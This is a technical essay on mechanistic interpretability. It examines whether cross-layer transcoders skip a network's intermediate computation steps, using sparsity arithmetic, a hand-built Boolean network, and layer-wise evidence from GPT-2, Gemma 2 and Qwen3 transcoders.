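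Hansen doesn't explain the result. The arithmetic above suggests that the tanh cancelled most of the change, but a short comment on a small experiment can't confirm this. L0 might also have stayed the same because something other than the penalty determines it, such as how hard each layer is to reconstruct. Either way, the trial is weak evidence about how a version with a separate tanh for each decoder, or with no tanh, would behave.

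The one clear effect Hansen saw was that the decoder norms varied more widely, which made it harder to choose the coefficient inside the tanh. Summing the norms may contribute, since it puts features much further apart on the curve. A feature that writes equally to 25 layers has 25 times the summed norm of a feature that writes to one, but only 5 times the joined norm. No single coefficient suits both features. Hansen suggests that adding a loss term on the decoder norms might help.

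Applying a separate tanh to each layer would penalise the shortcut and the faithful arrangement equally, and a half-and-half mixture more than either. The penalty would therefore give no reason to prefer the faithful arrangement. It would also no longer favour merging copies of a feature, which is why researchers built CLTs. A "Copenhagen" feature that strengthens the same signal at seven layers would incur the same penalty as seven copies of it. The merged feature would still take up less of the dictionary than the copies, but a shortcut also saves dictionary space.

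### What if the early feature is active too often?

The two-layer example assumed that the early feature is active exactly when the late result is needed. This is rarely true of a feature like "request for a capital", which is active for every state and country. If that feature wrote "Austin" every time, the reconstruction would be wrong on most of those tokens.

A CLT can avoid the error by splitting the early feature into two narrower ones: "request for a capital, with a Texan city" and "request for a capital, without one". Exactly one of them is active on any token where the original feature was active, so L0 at the early layer doesn't rise. The dictionary doesn't grow either, because the faithful arrangement also has two features, an early request feature and a late "Austin" feature. When the question is about Texas, the shortcut has one active feature and the faithful arrangement has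 two.

Splitting of this kind is common in sparse models. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes two yes-or-no features, $A$ and $B$, that are sometimes active together. A dictionary can represent them with two features or with three mutually exclusive ones: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both. The reconstruction is the same, but using three features lowers the average number active from $p_A + p_B$ to $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$, where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both $A$ and $B$ are active.

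In a CLT the split lowers L0 by more than this, because the feature for "both" detects what a later layer would otherwise have to detect. Suppose a late result $C$ occurs whenever $A$ and $B$ occur together. The faithful arrangement has features for $A$, $B$ and $C$, with an average L0 of $p_A + p_B + p_{AB}$. Three early features, for "only $A$", "only $B$" and "both", can replace them if the "both" feature also writes $C$ into the later layer. If $A$ and $B$ are each present on 10% of tokens and together on 5%, average L0 falls from 0.25 to 0.15, while the dictionary still has three features.

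Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the more general result that an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty never contains a feature that is active only while another feature is active. For example, it never contains both "labrador" and "dog", because every labrador is a dog. A dictionary with both can always lower its loss, either by splitting "dog" into breeds or by turning "dog" off wherever "labrador" is active. In a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations of a condition derived from this theory among 14 million pairs of features when the autoencoder ran on text like its training data.

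The result concerns dictionaries for a single vector, but if we join the MLP outputs of all layers into one long vector, a CLT with an L1 penalty on the joined norm faces nearly the same problem. If a late "Austin" feature is active only when an early "request for a capital" feature is active, the two are related in the same way as "labrador" and "dog". The faithful pair would then be unstable even if training had found it.

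Two differences limit this extension. Dorrell's theory leaves out the encoder, but a CLT can make the split only if an early feature can detect the relevant cases from the residual stream at its own layer. CLTs also normally use a tanh penalty or TopK instead of L1, though in the two-layer example both favour the merged feature more than L1 does. Merging lowers the L1 penalty with the joined norm from 2 to 1.41, a 29% reduction, compared with 42% for the tanh penalty and 50% for a count of active features.

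### Doesn't a shallow imitation need far too many features?

Lange and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. A shallow network can often imitate a deep one, but it typically needs many more units, so training should favor the faithful arrangement because it is more compact.

The loss depends on how many features are active, not on how many exist, so the objection is not decisive. Suppose a result depends on $k$ attributes, each with ten possible values. A compact CLT has one early feature for each value of each attribute. That makes $10k$ early features, of which $k$ are active on a token, and later features combine them step by step. The shallow alternative is a lookup table with one early feature for each combination of values, or $10^k$ in all. Only one of these is active on any token, and it writes both the attributes and the final result.

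| Attributes | Early features, compact | Active | Early features, lookup table | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 100,000 | 1 |

With four attributes, the table has 250 times as many early features but uses three fewer activations on every token. The difference is larger if we count the late features it replaces. With five attributes, the table is too large for a layer with 65,536 features, the size in the *CLT-Forge* run on Llama 3.2 1B.

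Researchers fix the size of the dictionary before training, and within that size an inactive feature adds almost nothing to the loss. In Anthropic's recipe, the only penalty on inactive features is a small term meant to bring unused features back into use. Its weight is 0.000003, compared with about 20 for the sparsity penalty.

Dorrell shows that a wide enough dictionary can reach its lowest possible loss by memorising the data completely, with one feature for each datapoint. If two features are active on a datapoint, a single feature that points in the direction of their sum can replace them with a lower sparsity penalty. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the penalty again falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ times that length.

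Ayonrinde and colleagues reach the same conclusion for L0 and compare the outcome to a nearest-neighbour lookup, which answers each query by finding the most similar stored example. They also observed this tendency in sparse autoencoders of different widths, trained on images of handwritten digits and all with the same reconstruction error. The features of the widest and sparsest autoencoders looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the features of those in the middle of the range looked like pen strokes that many digits share.

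Even a measure that penalizes larger dictionaries penalizes them only slightly. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging a dictionary by the number of bits needed to describe an activation with it. Each active feature takes about $B + \log_2 D$ bits, where $B$ is the precision of the feature's activation and $D$ is the dictionary size. With 7 bits of precision and 25,000 features, typical values for GPT-2, an active feature takes about 22 bits. Doubling the dictionary size adds one bit per active feature.

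The objection applies again once the dictionary is full. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that even Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoders fall far short of covering everything their models represent. When room is limited, a table entry for a rare combination takes the place of a feature that would reduce the error more often. Lange and colleagues also accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger settings and that a CLT may have to keep the intermediate steps there.

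Early features would probably handle common combinations, such as Dallas and its state capital, and late features would handle the rest. A late feature that derives the capital from the state might then be active for small Texan towns but not for Dallas. Researchers have seen similar gaps in sparse autoencoders and call them feature absorption. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A researcher would therefore overestimate how often a CLT skips the state if they tested it only on well-known cities, and underestimate it if they tested only obscure towns.

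### What works against shortcuts

A CLT has to match the output of every MLP, not just the network's final answer. Ameisen and colleagues hoped that this requirement, together with training on a broad range of texts, would reduce layer skipping, though they offer no guarantee.

The reconstruction requirement fixes what appears in each layer's output but not which feature puts it there. In the Dallas example, a CLT must write "Texas" at layer 6 because the network does. An early feature can write "Texas" there with one decoder and "Austin" at layer 10 with another. "Texas" is then present in the reconstruction, but no later feature reads it.

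Broad training data helps prevent shortcuts that rely on coincidence. If a feature writes "Austin" whenever a text mentions Dallas, it will be wrong on other texts about Dallas. But more data can't reveal a shortcut if the early information determines the result on every text.

Attention limits shortcuts more firmly, because a CLT replaces only the MLPs. If attention first brings "Dallas" or "Texas" to the last token at layer 15, only features at layer 15 or later can respond to that information there. A shortcut can therefore skip MLP steps only after the necessary information has reached the token.

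The faithful arrangement is also always available to a CLT. During training, each encoder reads the network's true residual stream rather than the CLT's reconstruction of it, so a feature at layer 10 can read "Texas" as the network wrote it even if the CLT reconstructed layer 6 badly. A CLT whose features write only to their own layer is a set of PLTs, so a CLT can represent anything that PLTs can.

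Features that read from later layers are also often more accurate, because an early feature has to approximate what several layers will compute. But a late feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than the sparsity weight $\lambda$ on a typical token where it is active. Suppose $\lambda = 20$, Anthropic's suggested default, and "Austin" is a vector of length 10 in the output of layer 10. If no early feature writes this vector, a late feature that does so removes a squared error of 100 and adds a sparsity penalty of about 20, so the loss falls by about 80.

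If an early feature already writes 60% of the vector, the missing part has length 4, so the late feature can remove a squared error of only 16, which is less than the sparsity penalty it adds. With these settings, the penalty outweighs the reduction in error once the shortcut writes more than about 55% of the vector. Training then favors leaving out the faithful feature and leaving the rest of the vector as reconstruction error.

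## What happens when the network's true algorithm is known?

A researcher who sets a network's weights by hand knows every step the network takes and can check a CLT against those steps. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026), Lange and colleagues did this with a small two-layer network. Their CLT reproduced the output of both layers on every possible input but left out the second layer's step.

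### The hand-built network

The network computes the Boolean function (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the function is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each of the four variables is +1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible combinations, and the function is true for four of them.

There is no attention, only two MLP layers that add their outputs to a residual stream. Lange and colleagues number these layers 0 and 1. Layer 0 has four neurons:

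$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On ±1 inputs, e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and f is 1 in the reverse case. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

At most one of e and f can be 1, and at most one of g and h, so the sum reaches 2 only if both XORs are true.

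In one true case, a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. Here e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are both ReLU(−3) = 0. Layer 1 computes i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If c changes to 1, c and d are equal, so g and h are both ReLU(−1) = 0. Only e is still nonzero, so i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so the four inputs, a–d, are still available to layer 1, but layer 1's weights on them are zero. The network therefore has no direct path from a–d to i, and any CLT feature that reads a–d and writes i into layer 1's output is a shortcut feature.

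### What the two transcoders learned

Lange and colleagues recorded each MLP's input and output activations on all 16 inputs, then trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on these records until it converged. They standardised the activations so that errors in the two layers counted equally. Features in layer 0 read a–d and have two decoders, one for each layer's output. Features in layer 1 have one decoder and read a–h, so the CLT could have copied the real second step with a single feature.

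They tried several strengths of the sparsity penalty. When the penalty was strong enough and the CLT had enough features, it stopped using layer 1 entirely and still reconstructed both outputs perfectly. In the version they examined most closely, about two features are active per input, all in layer 0, and only eight of that layer's 32 features are ever active.

Four of the eight features correspond to the four true inputs and write both the intermediate values and i. The other four each respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel any outputs that should be zero. For example, on a = 1, b = −1, c = d = 1, the CLT has to write only e. Features with positive decoder weights for i are also active on such inputs, but a feature with a negative weight brings the total back to zero. One feature is active on each true input, and two or three are active on each false one.

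Lange and colleagues call this a lookup table. Several of its entries overlap and correct each other, but nothing in it adds e, f, g and h.

An attribution graph drawn from this CLT would show arrows from the inputs to the early features, and from those features to i. The values e–h would be present in the reconstruction but have no effect on the answer. The reconstruction is perfect, so the graph would have no error nodes, and its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1.

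The PLT also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its layer-1 encoder matches the network's second step. The encoder has nonzero weights only on e–h and is active only on the four true inputs.

The PLT needed features in layer 1, but they did not have to read e–h. Four layer-1 features could have read a–d instead, each detecting one true input. On average 0.25 of them would be active per input, the same as with one feature that reads e–h, so L0 does not favor the correct version. Perhaps training produced it because one feature is easier to learn than four.

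The CLT's result also weakens a reason for optimism about transcoders in general. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms sort a list, but two that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. Olah makes this point about transcoders that replace the model one step at a time, each with a single nonlinearity. A CLT also matches the state after every step, but it can compute several of those states from the original input, much as someone could use the unsorted list to look up every later memory state in a table.

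### Was the shortcut sparser?

An idealised count shows how much sparser the shortcut could make the replacement model. The count is separate from Lange and colleagues' measurements and uses the network's raw outputs, before standardisation.

Each of e, f, g and h is active on four of the 16 inputs, so layer 0 averages 1 active neuron per input. Neuron i is also active on four inputs, which adds 0.25 to the average. A transcoder that copied these neurons would have an L0 of 1.25.

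Now give every input with a nonzero output its own early feature. There are 12 of these inputs, since only the four with a = b and c = d leave all five neurons at zero. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, the feature is

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. It writes e, g and i. The other features have the same form with different signs. Exactly one is active on each of the 12 inputs, so L0 is 12/16 = 0.75. No exact transcoder can do better: at most four inputs share the same outputs, so a constant bias can cover at most four without an active feature.

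An intermediate arrangement has a table in layer 0 that writes only e–h and a real second step in layer 1. The last column of the table below gives the average tanh penalty in units of λ, if each unit a feature writes counts as 1 inside the joined norm.

| Arrangement | Active in layer 0 | Active in layer 1 | Total | Tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the network's neurons | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
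| Table for e–h, real second step | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Table for everything | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Half of the reduction in L0 comes from merging neurons within layer 0, which a PLT can also do, and the other half comes from skipping the second step. The sparsity penalty therefore also pushes a PLT to depart from the network here, though not to drop layer 1.

The table needs 12 features because a single feature can't detect "e alone". That case covers two inputs, both with a = 1 and b = −1, where c and d are either both 1 or both −1. Any weighted sum high enough to activate the feature on both inputs is also high enough on at least one of the inputs where c and d differ, for the same reason that no single feature can detect a sum of 5.

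The trained CLT is far from this minimum. Its L0 of about 2 is higher than even the 1.25 of the network's own neurons, so a faithful arrangement with fewer active features was available and training did not find it. This complicates the claim that the CLT skipped the step because skipping is sparser. Lange and colleagues also tuned the sparsity penalty to reach an L0 of 2, and the PLT they analysed has the same L0.

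The result still fits the narrower argument that training penalizes extra decoders less than extra features. Once the CLT had its eight early features, a layer-1 feature for i would have raised L0 by another 0.25, while the early features could write i with decoders they already had. The CLT dropped layer 1 only when the sparsity pressure was strong enough, which also supports this argument. Training seems to have favored the option with the lower penalty at each stage without reaching the sparsest arrangement overall.

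### Cutting the link between the layers

If someone silences the neuron in layer 1, nothing writes i, and the network can no longer give the answer. That shows that layer 1 matters but not what it reads, because a network in which two layers jointly built one feature would also do worse if one of them were silenced.

Lange and colleagues therefore look at the interaction between the layers. Because e–h have their own directions, a researcher can hide them from layer 1 and change nothing else. For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, whose correct result is true, layer 0 still computes e = 1 and g = 1, but layer 1 now receives zeros, so i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. The true result is lost even though all four original inputs are still in the stream. If layer 1 had only been reinforcing a result layer 0 had already computed, or had read a–d directly, i would not have dropped to 0.

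In the idealised table, the cut changes nothing, because the feature for this input read a–d before layer 0 and its second decoder outputs i = 1 whatever happens afterwards.

The reverse intervention also separates the network and the table. The researcher sets all four inputs to 1, so that every neuron should be zero, and then writes e = 1 and g = 1 into the stream after layer 0. The network gives i = 1, but the table gives i = 0 because no feature in layer 1 reads what the researcher wrote. A transcoder with the true second step would match the network under both interventions.

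Such a cut is much harder in a language model, where isolating one intermediate quantity is a research problem in itself.

### An input outside the training set

The mechanisms can also give different answers without anyone altering the network. Let a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. This is not a Boolean input, but the network still computes an output for it:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(2+1-1) = 2, \qquad f = g = h = 0, \qquad i = \text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$$

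In the idealised table, the feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = d = 1 has an activation of 2 and correctly writes e = 2. The features for the true inputs are all zero, and the two closest to activating reach ReLU(3 − 3) = 0. The table therefore gives i = 0, so it matches layer 0 but not layer 1.

The difference comes from the ReLU in layer 0. Since c and d are equal, c − d − 1 is −1, and the ReLU sets this to zero before layer 1 adds anything up. Layer 1 then receives only e = 2, the same total as when both XORs are true. A table feature adds up all four inputs at once, so the shortfall in c − d cancels the excess in a − b.

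The network's answer is logically wrong here because c XOR d is false, but a faithful copy of the network has to make the same mistake. The trained PLT will make it if it weights e–h equally, since its total is also 2. We can't infer from this what the trained CLT does on this input, because its eight features respond to broader sets of inputs than the 12 in the table.

### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the outputs are right?

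In a comment on the work, Jacob Drori asked for a non-Boolean input on which the CLT and the network differ sharply, and asked whether the PLT does better there. He cares about unfaithfulness only insofar as it makes a circuit predict the wrong behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Lange liked the test but didn't accept it as a definition of faithfulness. Two models could correctly multiply any two numbers, familiar or not, even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication. On this view, faithfulness requires more than correct generalisation.

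Small trained networks give some support to Lange's side. *How far can observation take us* describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR. It is small enough to list every subcircuit, meaning every choice of neurons and connections to keep. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, so matching outputs, though necessary for a correct explanation, wasn't enough to pick one. Adding noise to the inputs, or replacing a 1 with a 10, didn't settle which of the best two was the better explanation. In a second network trained without noise, one subcircuit was more robust to noise, while another generalised better.

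Drori's concern also has practical evidence behind it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori pruned small language models down to the parts needed to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for pruning. The full model was right on 89% of such sentences, and on 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that did well on the pruning task. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders were the same, presumably because they chose the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model can't have been relying on that rule, since it was usually right on same-gender sentences.

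These circuits came from pruning, which directly optimises for the task. Drori therefore expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, but calls for someone to check whether they also make qualitatively wrong predictions about unseen prompts.

Much of the disagreement with Lange disappears if "behaviour" includes what a network does after someone intervenes on it. A model that multiplies by repeated addition keeps a running total. If a researcher changes that total halfway through, the answer changes in a way that the school method wouldn't predict. Cutting the link from e–h does the same in the Boolean network. Most people who read a circuit want to know which part to change and what will follow.

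A second commenter asked whether a one-layer CLT might be a faithful account of this function, since a single MLP layer can compute it. Lange agreed that a one-layer CLT can reconstruct the outputs perfectly "always and everywhere", but said it would not be faithful because the real circuit has two separate steps. In Lange's view, the goal of a CLT is to teach researchers how the model solved the task, not to reconstruct its outputs perfectly.

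A single layer can match i on the 16 Boolean inputs, but no single layer with a finite number of features can match it on all real numbers. Let u = a − b and v = c − d. When v = 3, i equals 1 at u = 1 and starts rising from there. When v = 0, i is flat at u = 1 and starts rising only at u = 2. To reproduce the first bend, a one-layer transcoder needs a feature that switches on at u = 1, and that feature does so for every value of v, including v = 0. Other features could cancel the bend only along the whole line u = 1, which would also remove it at v = 3.

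In this network, the missing step must cause a wrong output for some input, but the errors can be very small. Over a limited range of inputs, a wide enough layer can approximate i to any desired accuracy. A test based on outputs would find almost nothing within that range, but the cut link would still reveal the difference.

The one-layer account reliably predicts the network's answer on Boolean inputs, but it is wrong about how the network computes that answer because it gives e–h no role.

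### How far do 16 inputs generalise?

The Boolean task is unusually favourable to a lookup table. The CLT saw every input in the function's domain equally often, and had two layer-0 features available for each. A full table of 12 features fills less than half of that layer.

The same construction works for longer expressions. With $n$ pairs of inputs joined by AND, the network needs $2n$ neurons in the first layer and one in the second, and the average number of active neurons is $n/2 + 2^{-n}$. A table with one feature for each input that has a nonzero output needs $4^n - 2^n$ features, and the average number of active features is $1 - 2^{-n}$.

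| Pairs | Possible inputs | Neurons in the network | Average active | Features in the table | Average active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 1.25 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 64 | 7 | 1.63 | 56 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 256 | 9 | 2.06 | 240 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 17 | 4.00 | 65,280 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 262,144 | 19 | 4.50 | 261,632 | 1.00 |

The reduction in active features grows from 0.5 to 3.5, so the incentive gets stronger as the table becomes impractical. Eight pairs would take up nearly all of a layer with 65,536 features, and nine wouldn't fit. Another one-layer scheme might need fewer features, but more of them would have to be active at once, which would make the reduction smaller.

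A language model must handle far more combinations than this, so its CLT would have room only for the common ones, as with Dallas and the small Texan towns.

Olah tested what repetition does in an even simpler setting. The network has one layer and returns the absolute value of each number in its input. Most of the input numbers are zero and the rest are random. A transcoder trained on this usually learns the network's own mechanism, with one feature for the positive side of each number and another for the negative side. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature just for that input. It also shifted the three features that should have handled the input, so that they stayed off when it appeared.

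The network processes the repeated input like any other, so the new feature is unfaithful. But it replaces three active features with one on 5% of the data, which lowers average L0 by 0.1. Olah found that this memorisation depends on the product of the input's frequency and the strength of the training penalty on active features.

This transcoder has only one layer, so it has no intermediate step to skip, and Olah presents the work as very preliminary. The work does show that a transcoder can memorise one frequent input and use a general mechanism for the rest. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that memorises an input this way could have decoders to every later layer.

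The Boolean network also differs from a language model in that its intermediate values are as easy to read as possible. A layer-1 feature only had to add up four separate coordinates, and the CLT still didn't learn one. In a language model, an intermediate quantity usually overlaps with many others, which makes a faithful late feature harder to learn and would favour shortcuts. But the early information overlaps with other things too, which would make it harder to compute the late result with a shortcut feature. The overall effect of this difference is therefore harder to predict.

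## Do transcoders of real language models shift work to early layers?

CLTs of real language models shift work towards early layers, but less completely than the CLT of the Boolean network, whose second layer had no active features. The evidence is the number of active features at each layer for GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B-Base, and the share of edge weight that starts at each layer for Gemma 2 2B. Neither measure shows whether a CLT skipped a step, because features that later layers merely repeat would change both in the same way as a skipped step.

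### A matched pair on GPT-2 small

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They used 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The CLT and the PLTs both have 10,000 JumpReLU features per layer, with a target of about 12 to 15 active features per layer.

The PLTs are a control because, if layer 0 of GPT-2 needs more features than other layers, a CLT would activate more features there without moving any work. Lange and colleagues therefore trained the PLTs together on the sum of their losses over all layers. This uses the same sparsity weight for every layer and doesn't tune each layer to its own target, so L0 can differ between layers. One layer still can't help another, since PLTs share no parameters.

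In the PLTs, the number of active features was about the same at every layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the late layers had especially few. The likely cause is the CLT's decoders to later layers, since the set-ups otherwise match.

With a threefold difference, most of the features active on a token still read from layers 1 to 11. If layer 0 has exactly three times as many active features as each of the other 11 layers, it has 3 out of every 14, or 21%. Even at five times as many, its share would be 31%. But L0 counts every active feature equally, whether it determines the output or barely affects it.

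### Edge weights in Gemma 2 2B

Lange and colleagues' second measurement takes the weights into account. They drew attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with a CLT and with PLTs, and calculated how much of the contribution to the most probable next token comes from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$F(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges that start from features at layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge.

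With the PLTs, $F(n)$ grows roughly linearly, so all layers contribute about equally. With the CLT, $F(n)$ jumps at the start, and nearly all of the contribution comes from layers 0 and 1. If every layer of a 26-layer model contributed equally, two layers would account for about 8%.

This is the most dramatic of the three results, but the comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2. The CLT came from the *circuit-tracer* team, and *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* (Hanna and Piotrowski) lists it with about 98,000 features per layer. The PLTs come from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a suite of sparse models that Google DeepMind trained with its own method. Differences in dictionary size, sparsity or training method could therefore explain some of the gap between the two curves.

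The number of prompts is also uncertain, because Lange and colleagues give 60 in the text and 45 in the figure caption. They describe an equal mix of memorised sequences such as the MIT software licence, prompts they wrote themselves, and random sentences from the internet. The memorised sequences matter because a network may really use a direct path to recall memorised text. In a reply to a comment, Lange also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, although these should be the simplest.

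All of a feature's effect is also counted at the layer where it reads, however late it writes, so the jump in the curve shows only where the CLT gets its information. If effects were counted at the layers where features write, the CLT and the PLTs should look much alike for direct effects on the output, since both have to reproduce what each MLP writes.

Counting only positive edges can inflate the jump further. If one early feature adds 5 to the top token's score and another subtracts 4, the curve includes only the 5, although their combined effect is 1.

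Features that are always active could have a similar effect. Ameisen and colleagues' design has no bias terms, so a CLT built this way must use features to supply each MLP's average output. A single layer 0 feature that is active on every token can supply all of these averages while adding only one to L0. It would contribute to every graph but would not skip any steps, because the averages are the same on every prompt. Lange and colleagues found features that fire unconditionally at layers 0 and 1 of the CLT graph for the MIT licence, but they don't say how much of the overall jump comes from such features.

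### One budget for 36 layers

Zhuo and colleagues let their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base divide 360 active features per token among 36 layers, which they number from 1. Their baseline was a CLT with exactly 10 active features in every layer. The baseline's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), a measure of reconstruction error, indicates how hard each layer is to reproduce.

| Layer | FVU with 10 features in every layer | Active features with a shared budget |
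|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 5–12% | 13.8 |
| 16 | over 40% | 14.36 |
| Late layers before the last | around 25% | few |
| 36 | under 4% | 0.90 |

The number of active features peaks in the middle of the network. Most layers from 10 to 22 have between 12 and 14. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active features in a layer correlates with the layer's difficulty at 0.85. A CLT that moved everything as early as possible would not produce this profile.

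The pattern does not hold at either end of the network. Layer 3 gets almost as many features as layer 16, although it is far easier to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both this surplus and the shortage of features in the last layers to the low penalty on extra decoders, which lets features from earlier layers help reconstruct the last layers.

The 0.90 at layer 36, the most striking number, is weak evidence of shifted work because that layer is also very easy to reconstruct. The layers just before it are better evidence, because they get few features even though ten features left a quarter of their variance unexplained.

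This shift makes the late layers slightly less accurate. Compared with the fixed budget, the shared budget improves reconstruction in the first 27 layers by up to 2.0 percentage points and worsens it in the last nine by up to 2.2 points. The early features are therefore not perfect substitutes for the late features that the CLT lost. But the decline is small for layers that lost most of their budget, so earlier features must be able to write much of what those late features wrote.

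The JumpReLU version also peaks at layer 16, so the peak doesn't depend on the TopK rule. Its counts range from 1.35 to 28.49 and average 12.6. If difficulty determines much of the profile, that would also help explain why Hansen saw little change in the spread of L0 when he altered the decoder penalty in smaller Qwen3 CLTs.

All of Zhuo and colleagues' models are CLTs, so their study has no equivalent of Lange and colleagues' PLT control. Even in the baseline, early features help reconstruct the late layers, so those layers seem easier to reconstruct than they would with a PLT. Training a set of PLTs with one shared budget of 360 would show how many features each layer gets when features can write only to their own layer. Comparing that distribution with the CLT's would give a cleaner measure of how much work the CLT shifts.

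A peak in the middle doesn't rule out shortcuts either. A feature at layer 3 of this CLT has 34 decoders, and one at layer 16 still has 21. If the network computes an intermediate quantity at layer 22 and uses it at layer 30, a feature at layer 16 can skip that step without adding to the count at layer 1. In Qwen3, work shifts away from the last layers, and the features that take it over may read from the middle of the network as well as the beginning.

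Losing features in the last layers is unfortunate because those are the features a researcher can most easily connect to a particular part of the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in the per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, features that closely match a single MLP neuron make up almost none of the activity in early layers but more than half of it from the middle onwards. Across the transcoders in that study, features that match a neuron were also the ones that most reliably reappeared after retraining with a different random seed.

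### Would features that really persist give the same profile?

On a more charitable reading of these profiles, many early features and few late ones would mean that much of what the network computes early persists through many layers, and that little new appears near the end. This reading relies on the claim in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that a CLT can distinguish new features from those that earlier layers carry forward.

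A vector can last because it stays in the residual stream or because later MLPs amplify it. Staying in the stream requires no decoders, because a CLT reconstructs only what the MLPs write. Early features have something to write at late layers only if the late MLPs write something too. So the explanation that doesn't involve shortcuts is that later MLPs amplify the vector.

Amplification can explain even the surplus at layer 0. Suppose the sparsity weight is 20 and each of 12 MLPs writes the same weak feature as a vector of length 2. Representing the feature in a PLT would reduce the squared error at that layer by 4 but add a penalty of about 20, so the PLTs leave it out at every layer. A CLT can use one feature at layer 0 to remove the error at all 12 layers. The total reduction of 48 exceeds the penalty, so the CLT includes the feature. L0 then rises only at layer 0, even though the CLT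 hasn't skipped any of the network's intermediate steps.

Two made-up networks illustrate how much we can't tell from the profiles. Each has three MLP layers and works on a single token. In the first network, every layer writes one unit of "Copenhagen", and the output depends on the total. In the second, layer 1 writes "Copenhagen", layer 2 reads it and writes "Denmark", and layer 3 reads "Denmark" and writes "krone", which determines the output. Suppose the CLT represents each network with a single feature at layer 1, while the PLTs follow the network's actual steps. Suppose also that every edge between two PLT features, or from a PLT feature to the output, has weight 1.

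| Measure, for layers 1, 2 and 3 | Amplification | Chain that the CLT skips |
|---|---|---|
| Active PLT features | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Active CLT features | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cumulative CLT contribution | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Cumulative PLT contribution, edges to the output only | 33%, 67%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Cumulative PLT contribution, all edges | 50%, 83%, 100% | 33%, 67%, 100% |

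The CLT's numbers are the same for both networks, although it describes the first acceptably and leaves out two steps of the second. Adding a PLT control doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because the PLTs' feature counts are also the same. The control shows that the CLT moved something, which is what Lange and colleagues used it for, but it doesn't show what the CLT moved.

Only the PLTs' contribution curve differs, and its meaning depends on which edges it includes. A straight line points to amplification if the curve includes only edges to the output, and to a chain if it includes all edges. Lange and colleagues' description could fit either version because they mention contributions to the top output token but also collecting all positive edges in the circuit. A real network also contains many circuits of both kinds, and their curves add up, so the straight line for Gemma's PLTs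 fits either explanation of the CLT's early jump.

Lange and colleagues call the GPT-2 and Gemma results indirect evidence, because no true circuit is known for these models to compare with. The results do confirm their theory's prediction that a CLT will give early features extra work. That should raise our confidence that shortcuts occur only modestly, since researchers designed CLTs to merge repeated features and would have expected some shift to early layers even without shortcuts.

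### How long do features last?

Amplification would be a less convincing explanation for the shift if features rarely stayed active over many layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) offers some evidence on this. It trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer, so the same feature could be active at any depth. The researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

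Instead, a feature was often active at only one layer on a given token, and that layer varied between tokens. The variance of a feature's activity over layers was about a hundred times greater across many tokens than within a single token. If features had stayed active after first appearing, their activity would have been spread over many layers on each token as well.

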